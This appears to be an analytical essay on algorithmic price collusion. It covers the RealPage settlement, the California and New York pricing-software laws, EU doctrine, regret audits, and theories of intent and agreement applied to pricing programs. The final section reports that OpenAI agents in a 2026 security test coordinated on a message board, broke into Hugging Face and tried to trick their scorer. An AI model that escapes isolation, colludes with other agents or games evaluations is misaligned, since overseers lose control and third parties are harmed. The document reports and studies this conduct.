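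The plaintiffs alleged under Section 1 of the Sherman Act that landlords agreed to share their data through RealPage, and that they agreed with RealPage to use software that would align their rents. Neither theory requires landlords to have agreed on a rent among themselves. But courts weigh the harms of an information exchange against its benefits, so the plaintiffs would have had to show that it harmed competition.

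The RealPage case had more evidence of what people understood than the hotel guests' case did. A manager at Greystar, one of the landlords, testified that she knew competing landlords' data went into a single pool. A RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". The software set a price floor and a price ceiling based on competitors' rents. It did not recommend rents below the floor but could recommend rents above the ceiling. These rules were a design choice, so they are better evidence of purpose than a pattern a model learned by itself.

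It is less clear how much the software raised rents. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord had raised its rents by more than 25 percent within 11 months of adopting the software. Without a comparison to similar buildings, nobody can tell how much of that increase the software caused. A lawyer for RealPage said the company's use of data had lowered rents and reduced vacancies.

### What data the software may use

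RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) has separate rules for running the software and for training its models.

When the software runs, it may use a landlord's own data and public information, such as the rents that competitors advertise. It generally may not use nonpublic data from buildings with other owners. One exception applies when a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building. RealPage may then use another owner's records, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same records for competing landlords.

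RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. Suppose two tenants sign leases on 1 January 2025, one for 12 months and the other for 15. RealPage could train on the first lease from January 2026, but would have to wait until April for the second. It may train only one model on other landlords' rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Its three current models may not distinguish places smaller than a state, and any new model trained on such data must treat the whole country as one area. RealPage must retrain any model that breaks these rules.

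The judgment also changes how the software works. The software must let landlords allow recommendations to fall as far below the floor as they can rise above the ceiling. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one. A landlord that wants the software to accept recommendations automatically must choose the limits itself.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) justifies the data limits on the principle that firms should not base prices on insight from competitors' confidential data. The limits directly address the third cause of high prices, but a program that can see advertised rents could still learn to respond to a rival's price cut.

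The age limit may not prevent errors in estimating demand either. Suppose the renewal model is trained on data from years when most landlords raised their rents together. Tenants who received a high offer had few cheaper places to go, so the model could estimate that tenants rarely leave. It might then keep recommending high rents without any current data from rivals. One term does address common design by barring RealPage from using the same artificial demand curve for competing landlords in a metropolitan area, even if it built the curve without anyone's private data.

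A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The judgment lasts seven years, although the Department can end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the Department may inspect the code and documents on how RealPage trains its models. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and no court decided whether it had broken the law. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, reported after the approval that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

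Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 landlords. A Tennessee court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that case (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

In July 2026, the Department filed a proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge that contains a stricter rule. It would bar any pricing software that Willow Bridge develops itself from using other companies' nonpublic data, even for training (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). This rule is simpler to enforce than the RealPage settlement's limit on the age of data. But it could prevent a small landlord from building an accurate model, even if the model's forecasts would have done no harm.

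### California and New York

These settlements bind only the companies that signed them. In October 2025, California and New York passed laws that apply more widely. California's AB 325 amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust statute, while New York's law covers only residential rents.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term | An algorithm that performs a "coordinating function" among landlords |
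| Prohibited conduct | Using or distributing it as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt its recommendation | Setting rents with it, or helping landlords agree not to compete by operating or licensing it |
| State of mind | None stated beyond what conspiracy or coercion requires | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
| What a plaintiff must plead | Facts that make a conspiracy plausible, or facts showing coercion | Facts showing the prohibited use or help, and the state of mind |

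California's definition of a common pricing algorithm, which Troutman's *Algorithmic accountability* quotes, refers to "competitor data" without requiring that the data be confidential. It could therefore cover a tool that two petrol stations both use to track posted prices. But the law prohibits such a tool only if there is a conspiracy or coercion, so Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* suggests that it may not prohibit anything that was previously legal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) likewise described an earlier version of the bill as a clarification.

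The rule on coercion seems to go further, because a plaintiff who relies on it need not show that competitors agreed. It would obviously apply to a supplier that threatened to cut off landlords who rejected its recommended rents. It is less clear whether the rule covers milder pressure, such as scoring users on how often they override a recommendation.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a conspiracy case. A complaint under the Cartwright Act need only make an agreement plausible, and doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Paul, Weiss's *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts this with a stricter federal standard. The difference may be smaller in practice, since the Third Circuit also asked only whether the Atlantic City guests' claims were plausible. At trial, a California plaintiff still has to prove the agreement.

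In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a California court ruled for a rental software company because its program did not combine competitors' private data to suggest rents. The ruling came in 2025, before AB 325 took effect. *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* (Bershteyn, Kreiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case and comes from a law firm that represents Caesars and Greystar in similar disputes. Under AB 325, a program like Yardi's might now count as a common pricing algorithm if it used rivals' public rents, but renters would still need evidence of a conspiracy or coercion to win.

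New York's law avoids the problem of agreement more directly. A landlord's prohibited use of the software "shall be considered an unlawful agreement" (quoted in Rosen, *Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025), so a renter would not have to show that the landlord had dealt with its rivals. The landlord must have acted knowingly or with reckless disregard, and the same standard applies to suppliers that help landlords agree not to compete. A landlord that ignored a warning about pooled data could therefore be liable, although recklessness would not be enough for a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act.

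The law may also apply to landlords who use only public information. CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge* says it bans using any type of pooled rental data for pricing, whereas RealPage's federal settlement allows public data. RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. A federal judge in Manhattan found the company "marginally" likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request. The injunction covers only part of the law, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

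Neither state's law would normally apply to two sellers that trained separate programs on posted prices. The laws would therefore not normally cover the agents in the 2020 experiment, or separate programs that make wrong predictions about their customers.

### Awareness in European law

The European Court of Justice considered a restriction imposed through software in *Eturas* (2016). Many Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through the same online booking system. Its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3 percent cap on discounts, then changed the software to apply it. An agency could still give a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps.

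The Court held that if an agency knew what the message contained, a national court could presume that it had taken part in a concerted practice, even if it never replied. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it to the authorities, or offering other evidence, such as proof that it regularly gave discounts above the cap. Proof that the administrator had sent the message could support a finding that an agency had read it, but only together with other evidence and if the agency had a chance to show otherwise.

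A hotel or landlord could be in a similar position if its supplier announced that an update would stop clients from undercutting each other. Whether the firm knew of the announcement would then matter more than how the program learned. The rule could be harsh on a small firm that saw the announcement and did nothing. It also does not help against separate programs that learned to keep prices high without any announcement.

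The European Commission's guidelines of September 2026 cover Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position. Several firms can hold such a position together without an agreement. According to The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), the guidelines note that enforcers have rarely used the article against tacit collusion, but that wider use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. An algorithm from a platform or other third party can help firms settle on the same price, and AI can make it easier for them to see whether the others keep to it.

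Firms must also have something to lose by departing from the common policy. The prospect of a return to ordinary competition can be enough, so an enforcer would not have to prove that the programs contain a special punishment rule. Competitors and customers must be too weak to disrupt the high prices. This approach suits programs that respond to each other, but it is less suited to sellers that have no memory of their rivals' prices and keep their own prices high because their profit estimates are wrong.

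But collective dominance is not itself illegal. The guidelines concern exclusionary abuses, which keep competitors out of a market. Two sellers whose programs charge $6 instead of the competitive $4 might be collectively dominant, but under these guidelines the Commission would also need evidence that they had tried to exclude a competitor. It could in principle challenge the prices themselves as unfair under Article 102, but it would then have to decide what a fair price was.

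### Harrington's ban on collusive programs

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Harrington proposed making certain pricing programs illegal whether or not the firms had communicated. Enforcers would look for prohibited properties by reading the code or by feeding the program different price histories and seeing how it responds.

To decide which properties to prohibit, researchers would train many programs in simulated markets. They would then look for properties that were common among the programs that reached prices above the competitive level and rare among those that reached competitive prices. An obvious candidate is a reward-punishment scheme.

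The property has to be rare among competitive programs because most programs on the market may be competitive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are collusive, and a test flags 80 percent of them and 4 percent of the other 900. It would correctly flag 80 programs and wrongly flag 36, so nearly a third of the accused firms would be innocent. If the test instead flagged 90 percent of the collusive programs and 60 percent of the others, 86 percent of the accused firms would be innocent.

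Ordinary competitors often cut their prices when a rival does, so such a cut is not enough to show retaliation. In the example with a competitive price of $4, a seller's most profitable price for today is $3 plus a quarter of its rival's price. If the rival drops from $6 to $4.50, an ordinary competitor would cut its own price from $4.50 to $4.13. A test for retaliation must require a larger cut than this. Even then, it could cover a shop that promises to match any lower price, which is usually lawful.

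Harrington's proposal is best suited to learned strategies, but even these would be hard to identify if coordination is a property of the two programs together, as the tests on Q-learning agents suggest. The proposal could also allow programs that don't react to rivals at all, even if errors in their estimates keep prices high, and programs that use a rival's confidential data without punishing anyone.

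The proposal could also punish a firm that doesn't know what its program has learned. A legislature could reduce this problem by first ordering firms to replace a prohibited program, and fining only those that refuse or that ignored earlier test results.

### An audit for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), proposed testing a seller's records instead of its program. The test measures the seller's swap regret, meaning the profit it missed by not replacing each of its prices with the best alternative. If p(t) is the price it charged in period t, and u(t, q) is the profit it would have earned that period at price q with its rivals' prices unchanged, its average regret over T periods is

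(1/T) × Σₚ max over q of Σ [u(t, q) − u(t, p)],

where the inner sum covers the periods in which p(t) = p. The seller passes if the result is close to zero.

In the $4 example, two sellers that both charge $6 every day fail, because each has a regret of $4.50 a day, the extra profit it could have made by undercutting the other. If both charge $4, neither has any regret, so both pass.

The auditor doesn't normally know what a seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. The 2024 proposal solves this by having programs choose prices at random, with a known probability for every price. If a program charges $4.50 on 5 percent of days, the auditor counts the profit from each of those days 20 times to estimate what the seller would have earned by charging $4.50 every day. To pass, a seller can use a program that keeps swap regret low, occasionally try other prices, and save its prices,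 probabilities and sales.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang relaxed this requirement in a 2025 follow-up. A seller no longer has to try every price, but the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the records. A firm with too little data can therefore fail the audit even if its prices are competitive.

The amount of data needed could be a problem for firms that rarely change their prices. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that a standard program choosing among k prices over n periods has an average regret of at most 2h√(ln k / n), where h is the highest possible profit per period. With 15 prices, it takes about 4,300 periods to guarantee a regret below 5 percent of h. That is 15 days if prices change every five minutes, but nearly 12 years if they change daily. A program will often do better than this worst case. But the formula assumes that the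 program learns what every price would have earned, and covers a weaker kind of regret than the audit uses.

The audit's main advantage is that it works whatever the cause of high prices. It can detect a seller that keeps its price high because it expects retaliation, one that relies on an old estimate, and one that follows a supplier's inflated recommendations. But it misses data sharing if each seller's price is still its best reply to the others. Two hotels might learn from pooled bookings that the city will be full and each charge the most profitable price given the other's. Neither would have any regret, even if their supplier had revealed confidential information.

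Sellers can also pass by exaggerating their costs. If the sellers in the example claimed that each unit cost them $3, their best reply to a price of $6 would be $6, and the cartel price would show no regret. The 2025 proposal therefore has the regulator limit the costs a seller may claim. If the limit were $1, the sellers could still pass at about $4.67.

A small tolerance for error has a similar effect. When both sellers charge p and have no costs, their regret is 9/8 × (p − 4)² dollars a day. If the auditor ignored regret of up to 50 cents a day, which is less than 2 percent of competitive profit, the sellers could again charge about $4.67, a third of the way to the monopoly price.

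A seller charging $3 also has regret under the same formula, so a firm could fail the audit for charging too little unless the regulator excludes such cases. A firm could also fail if it keeps its price high only because it expects rivals to match a cut. A ban based on the audit would therefore make some tacit collusion illegal.

In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) defend the audit's focus on outcomes by arguing that rules against information exchange conflict with learning. Two programs that learn only from their own profits can develop linked patterns of prices. Each can then earn more by responding to the pattern than by charging any single fixed price, so the pattern contains useful information about the other seller. They proved that, for a broad class of programs, there are games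 in which low swap regret makes such patterns unavoidable.

This is a good objection to a rule requiring programs' prices to be completely independent. It is weaker against the California and New York laws, which Hartline and colleagues also criticise. The proof concerns specially constructed games, and the researchers acknowledge that similar programs reach ordinary competitive outcomes in some standard pricing markets. A regulator can also stop a supplier from pooling landlords' confidential leases without prohibiting everything a program might infer from its own sales.

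## Whether a trained program can intend or agree

An auditor can measure a seller's regret without establishing anyone's intent, but US prosecutors must prove an agreement and a guilty state of mind in a criminal price-fixing case. If nobody told the software to raise prices, prosecutors may look for both in the software itself.

One useful test case is the memoryless learner from the market with two prices, which settled on the high price because it had a poor, outdated estimate for the low one. Another is a language model that writes a plan to avoid a price war before it sets its price. The program, its designer and the firm that uses it may each have intended something different, so an answer about one does not settle the question for the others.

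### Taking the outcome for granted

Formal definitions of intention often rely on a counterfactual. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as intended if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

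The same reasoning works for prices. In the market where the competitive price is $4 and the monopoly price is $6, suppose a manager charges $6 and expects the rival to do the same, but to drop to $4 for good after any price cut. Charging $4.50 would then earn $31.50 a day from the second day on, less than the $36 the manager earns at $6. If the rival were certain to stay at $6 whatever the manager did, charging $4.50 would earn $40.50 a day, and the manager would switch. The manager therefore charges $6 in order to keep the rival's price high.

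Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, wrote this idea as a formula. An agent that takes action a intends to affect the outcomes O if

E[U(a)] ≤ max over a′ of E[U(a′, with O as it would be under a)].

U measures how much the agent values a result, E is the average over what it thinks might happen, and a′ stands for the other actions in a comparison set. In the example, a is charging $6, O is the rival's price, and the inequality holds because 36 is less than 40.50. O must also leave out anything the inequality doesn't need. Otherwise the manager would count as intending the weather too, since the inequality still holds if the weather is fixed along with the rival's price.

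The answer can depend on which prices an expert compares. If the expert compared $6 only with $2, the test would show no intention, because $2 earns just $28 even when the rival stays at $6. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model, so two experts could reach opposite conclusions about the same seller.

Their definition also has a problem when chance is involved, because it treats the best outcome the agent thought possible as the one the agent intended. Suppose the rival's software occasionally breaks down and charges $8, whatever the manager does. The manager earns $48 on those days, so the definition implies that the manager intended the rival to charge $8, not $6. Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing an outcome only in the circumstances where the agent wanted to bring it about. The manager then intends the $6 price on ordinary days and has no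 intention about the breakdowns.

### The memoryless learner

To apply these formulas to a program, an investigator would need to know what it values and expects. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which the investigator fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two approaches agree if the agent finds the best policy after every such change and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

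In one example, a video game agent was supposed to collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it was not going there just to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route. Training had given the two agents different goals, even though their task was the same.

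The memoryless learner stores two estimates, about 8 for the high price and 5.5 for the low one. It has no representation of a rival, so its model contains no rival's price to hold fixed. It also fails the behavioural test. If the investigator fixes the rival at the high price, the learner keeps charging the high price and earning $8, although the low price would now earn $10 every day. It cannot have chosen the high price to influence its rival. At most it intends to earn a profit. If its estimate for the low price were also 8, it would charge the low price.

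The behavioural test can mislead an investigator who retrains the program instead of testing the settled version. If the rival's price were fixed high from the first day, the learner would start with the low price, earn $10 and keep charging it. Because this differs from its original behaviour, the test, read literally, would imply that it originally intended to keep the rival's price high. But the learner would behave differently only because it had recorded different profits. Ward and colleagues warn that their behavioural definition could cover a very broad range of systems, and that it is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. This learner does not resemble one closely, since its settled version misses $2 a day that it could easily earn.

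The people behind the program can still have had the intention it lacks. If a firm had been certain that its rival would keep charging the high price anyway, it would still have bought the program to save staff time, but it would have had no reason to buy it just to stop the rival from cutting prices. The designer may likewise have left out the calculation for untried prices to keep the code simple, or because prices stayed higher without it in trials, and the finished program would be identical in either case.

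### The language model with a plan

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that the model intended to get the user medical attention. In another test, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". The model stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept going when the user said "apple" instead.

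An investigator could test a pricing agent in the same way. Suppose both sellers in the 2020 market charge 1.78, and the investigator adds to one agent's prompt that its rival will stay at 1.78 whatever the agent does. If the agent was keeping its price up to prevent a price war, it now has good reason to cut to about 1.60, the most profitable response to a rival charging 1.78. For comparison, the investigator could run the test again with a prompt saying instead that something irrelevant, such as the colour of the rival's packaging, will stay the same.

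The model intended to keep its rival's price high only if three things are true. First, it expected its rival to respond to the price it set. Second, this expectation influenced the price it chose. A sentence in its plan stating the expectation does not guarantee that influence. Third, if it cuts its price after the assurance, it does so because a price war is no longer a danger. Changing GPT-4's notes changed its prices, so a plan can influence prices, but that experiment did not hold the rival's price constant.

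The last condition is the hardest to check, because a new sentence in a prompt can change more than the investigator meant it to. In a test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers suggest that it may not have recognised the text until the user named the explosive, or that the name led it to put avoiding harm above being helpful. A pricing agent might similarly become suspicious of a rival that promises never to change its price. If it kept charging 1.78, it might also be bad at finding the best reply.

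Even clear evidence that a program intended to collude would show only the program's intent, not the firm's. The firm may have told the program only to maximise long-run profit and never have read its plans.

### Legal definitions for software

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, started from criminal law instead of philosophy, so that a developer's definition of intent has some chance of matching a court's. The table applies Ashton's four conditions for direct intent, the highest level of intent, to each program. Here, the result is that the rival keeps its price high.

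| Condition | Memoryless learner | Language model with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| It could have acted differently | Yes | Yes |
| It can observe or infer the result | No | Yes, because its prompt lists the rival's prices |
| It foresees that its action could cause the result | No | Yes, if it expects the rival to respond |
| It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause it | No | Yes, because a lower price was available |

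Ashton notes that learners of the first kind may not predict any particular result of their actions. The language model meets these conditions more easily than the counterfactual test, because the second half of the last condition does not require an aim. Ashton defends this part with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. A court would infer the aim from the act. But in a market with few sellers, the condition would cover far too much. A shop that raises its price from $4 to $5 because its costs have risen may foresee that its rival will raise its price too. Keeping the price at $4 would have been less likely to cause that, so the shop would count as intending its rival's increase.

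Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that an agent doesn't want but is almost certain will follow if its plan succeeds. The standard example is a person who bombs a plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die if the bomb works. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition alone, the bomber did not intend the deaths, because the money was the only reason for the bomb. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds oblique intent to that definition to cover such cases.

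High prices have such a side effect too, because they make some customers stop buying. The seller gains nothing from those customers going without the product, so the counterfactual test would not count that outcome as intended. But a seller that was almost certain of the outcome would have intended it obliquely. Under *Gypsum*, such knowledge can amount to criminal intent even if the outcome was not intended under the counterfactual test.

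A program's intent could be useful evidence of its owner's intent, though Ashton does not claim that it is proof. An owner who can test a program for intent will find it harder to plead ignorance. The owner could not be held liable as an accessory, because an accessory has to help someone else commit a crime and a program cannot legally commit one.

Courts have looked to the programmer rather than the program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known and intended when setting that price months earlier. This made sense because the program always gave the same output for the same input. A trained pricing policy that has stopped learning also does this, but its designer never chose the individual prices.

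### When nobody can read the reasons

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that intent tests fail for software whose decisions nobody can explain. Some tests concern whether a person intended an unlawful effect, some concern the reasons for a decision, and others require evidence of intent before a case can begin. In a 2017 appeal over spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, the programmer had testified that the trader wanted the orders to act like a decoy. With a learning program, there may be no such witness. Bathaee imagines a program told only to make a profit that learns to place and cancel orders and to repost misleading news. Its creator could truthfully deny having planned any of this.

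The argument explains well why we can infer little about a designer from a learned strategy, but opacity may not be the main reason. Anyone can read the memoryless learner's two numbers and see why it charges the high price, yet no one can tell from them what its designer or owner wanted. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, also points out that many systems are opaque only because they are secret or complicated. Courts can order disclosure of the secret ones and consult experts about the complicated ones. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, objects that calling AI autonomous and unexplainable can distort how liability is assessed, because people decide how to apply AI.

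Bathaee would keep ordinary intent tests for transparent software that people supervise, and relax them as transparency and supervision decrease. If a program acts alone, the question would be whether its owner took reasonable care in testing, limiting and monitoring it. If the program is also opaque, using it at all could be careless. A firm that never looked at its language model's plans would be in a weak position under this approach. But relaxing the intent test would not be enough to establish price-fixing, because the plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement.

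### Standards for the people who use it

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare a program to an agent that acts for a person and creates risks but has no intentions of its own. They propose that courts stop looking for intentions inside programs and, where the law requires an intention, presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonableness. They argue that subjective standards protect human liberty and keep people from being afraid to act lawfully, and that a program needs neither protection.

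Their approach has the advantage of treating the two test programs alike. The designer of the memoryless learner should have checked what happens when two copies of it compete, and the firm using the language model should have tested it against likely rivals, regardless of what the models' notes contain.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to measure such carelessness separately from intention. They start with how much more likely the harm was under the chosen action than under an alternative, and reduce this figure if the alternative was costly:

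blame = (increase in probability) × (N − extra cost)/N.

N is larger than any of the costs, and increasing it gives cost less weight. Suppose a program's standard settings lead to high prices in 90 percent of tests, and settings with more exploration do so in 20 percent. If the second version costs $200 more and N is $1,000, the firm's degree of blame is (0.9 − 0.2) × (1,000 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.56. The calculation can use probabilities other than the ones the firm believed. In one of their examples, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, and they judge the doctor by what the warnings would have shown. A firm that ran no tests could similarly be judged by the results it should have had.

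In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) object that Ayres and Balkin make too much of the fact that programs have no mental states. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, so the question is when they should treat a program's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs. Intent is also hard to infer from pricing conduct, because an agent that punishes price cuts can charge the same price as one with an outdated estimate.

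A more serious difficulty is that the liability would fall on people, whose liberty the subjective standards exist to protect. In a criminal case, convicting a manager for a program's foreseeable effects would come close to applying the instruction the Supreme Court rejected in *Gypsum*. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with a program. But in the United States, a human manager may match a rival's high prices on purpose if there is no agreement, so their principle gives no reason to hold a firm liable when its program does the same. A legislature could impose a stricter duty for software, but it would need a different justification, such as the risk that programs will coordinate more often than people do.

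### The program as part of the company

US law usually treats employees' states of mind as the company's. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis warned that companies would escape most liability as software took over decisions such as setting prices. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2020) responds with an idea from philosophy, that a mind includes any outside system that helps it think well enough, such as a calculator or a card index. A company's mind would then include its algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes that a company should be liable for an algorithm as it is for a human employee, if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it.

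This proposal would change little for the two test programs. An employee would break no law by always charging whatever price had earned the most, or by privately planning to avoid a price war. The proposal matters more when programs communicate. If the agents in Anthropic's pricing game had been employees of competing firms, their agreement on minimum prices would have been ordinary price-fixing, even if their managers knew nothing about it.

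The comparison with employees is less clearly fair. Ashton considers the argument that a company can have intentions only because it consists of people who have them. If that is right, the law can reasonably treat an employee's purpose as the company's, but a program has no purpose to attribute to the company. Diamantis could reply that the rule is about who should pay for harm, and that a company that profits from a program should pay for the harm it causes. That is a good reason for civil liability, but a weaker one for a criminal conviction, which also condemns the company for its state of mind.

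Another difficulty is that the firm using the software may not control it. A hotel may benefit from pricing software that its supplier runs and retrains, so if the software is treated like an employee, the supplier might be the better candidate for its employer. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) aims to let auditors measure what a company knows. Such measures could help show what information was available to a firm through its software, but they would not by themselves show that any manager knew it.

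### Whether two programs can share a plan

An agreement needs more than two sellers with the same intention. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of what else it takes for people to intend something together. In his view, if two people share an intention to paint a house, each intends that they paint it together. Each also intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and through individual plans that fit together, so one can't insist on red while the other insists on blue. Both know all this, and each knows that the other does.

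Two memoryless learners fail at the first step, because neither represents the other. The Q-learning agents in the 2020 experiment come closer, since each responds to the other's prices, but the rematching tests suggest that neither has a general strategy for keeping prices high. On Bratman's account, a common plan must consist of intentions held by each party, and mutual adaptation alone does not provide them.

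Section 1 requires at least two parties, so a plan held by the pair as a single agent would not be an agreement. One could still argue that the pair has such a plan although neither agent does. Ashton mentions a similar case, in which a bee colony chooses a new nest site collectively after scouts have inspected the candidates.

Two language models could in principle meet Bratman's conditions. Each would need to have a plan for both of them to keep prices high, and to rely on the other having the same plan. The models in Fish and colleagues' experiment could not exchange messages, so mutual knowledge of a plan would be hard to achieve. The agents in Anthropic's game could write to each other, and they come much closer.

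A positive result on the counterfactual test can count against a shared intention. An agent that cuts its price as soon as it is sure its rival won't respond was trying to keep the rival's price high. But someone who intended to paint a house with someone else would not stop on learning that the other person was certain to finish their half. The agent treats its rival's reaction as just another fact about the market.

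A court could not adopt Bratman's account unchanged as its definition of agreement. Two managers who keep prices high without communicating might satisfy it, although US law permits what they do. A cartel member who promises to keep prices high while secretly planning to cheat would not satisfy it, but may still have made an illegal agreement. The account is more useful for explaining what two separately trained programs lack.

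People can also be to blame for a joint result without a common plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who each expect the others to overfish and together destroy the stock. Each is only slightly to blame, because holding back alone would have changed almost nothing, but the group is almost fully to blame. A firm with only one rival has less of an excuse. In the two-price example, either firm alone could have prevented the high prices by giving its program a different starting estimate.

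## The OpenAI agents of July 2026 and California's lawsuit

Questions about intent and agreement also come up when AI agents misbehave together outside a market. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

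Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI trying to determine the agents' goals. They published their findings in August as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had far more evidence than investigators of pricing software usually have, because the agents had written down their reasoning and sent each other tens of thousands of messages. California later sued OpenAI over the incident, but its case concerns the company's conduct and does not depend on the agents' goals.

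### Agents that already had the answers

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. They had not intended this, and OpenAI's agents received many of these impossible tasks.

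Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by another route. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. The agents' belief was still reasonable, because the test's published code does include the check, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the METR report pointed out.

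This is the best evidence of motive. An agent that already has the answer gains little from stealing an answer key, but it has good reason to find out how the scorer works. The agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs on Hugging Face that would show this. Even before the attack, most activity on the message board was on projects to trick the scorer.

Other accounts describe the motive differently. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that the agents acted "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the agents obtained solutions to problems that had stumped them. The accounts are partly compatible, since the agents were trying to pass the test and learning about the scorer was a way to do so.

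An investigator could apply the counterfactual test of intention by assuring an agent that the scorer would accept any correct flag, then checking whether it still tried to get into Hugging Face. METR could not run this test on the internal research model that powered about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

### How confident METR was

METR worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

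At first OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, most chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. The later set included nearly every agent that had used the board. To check this, METR picked 100 messages at random and found the exact action that had sent the message for 93 of them. It estimates that the final records capture a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

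METR then had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
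| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

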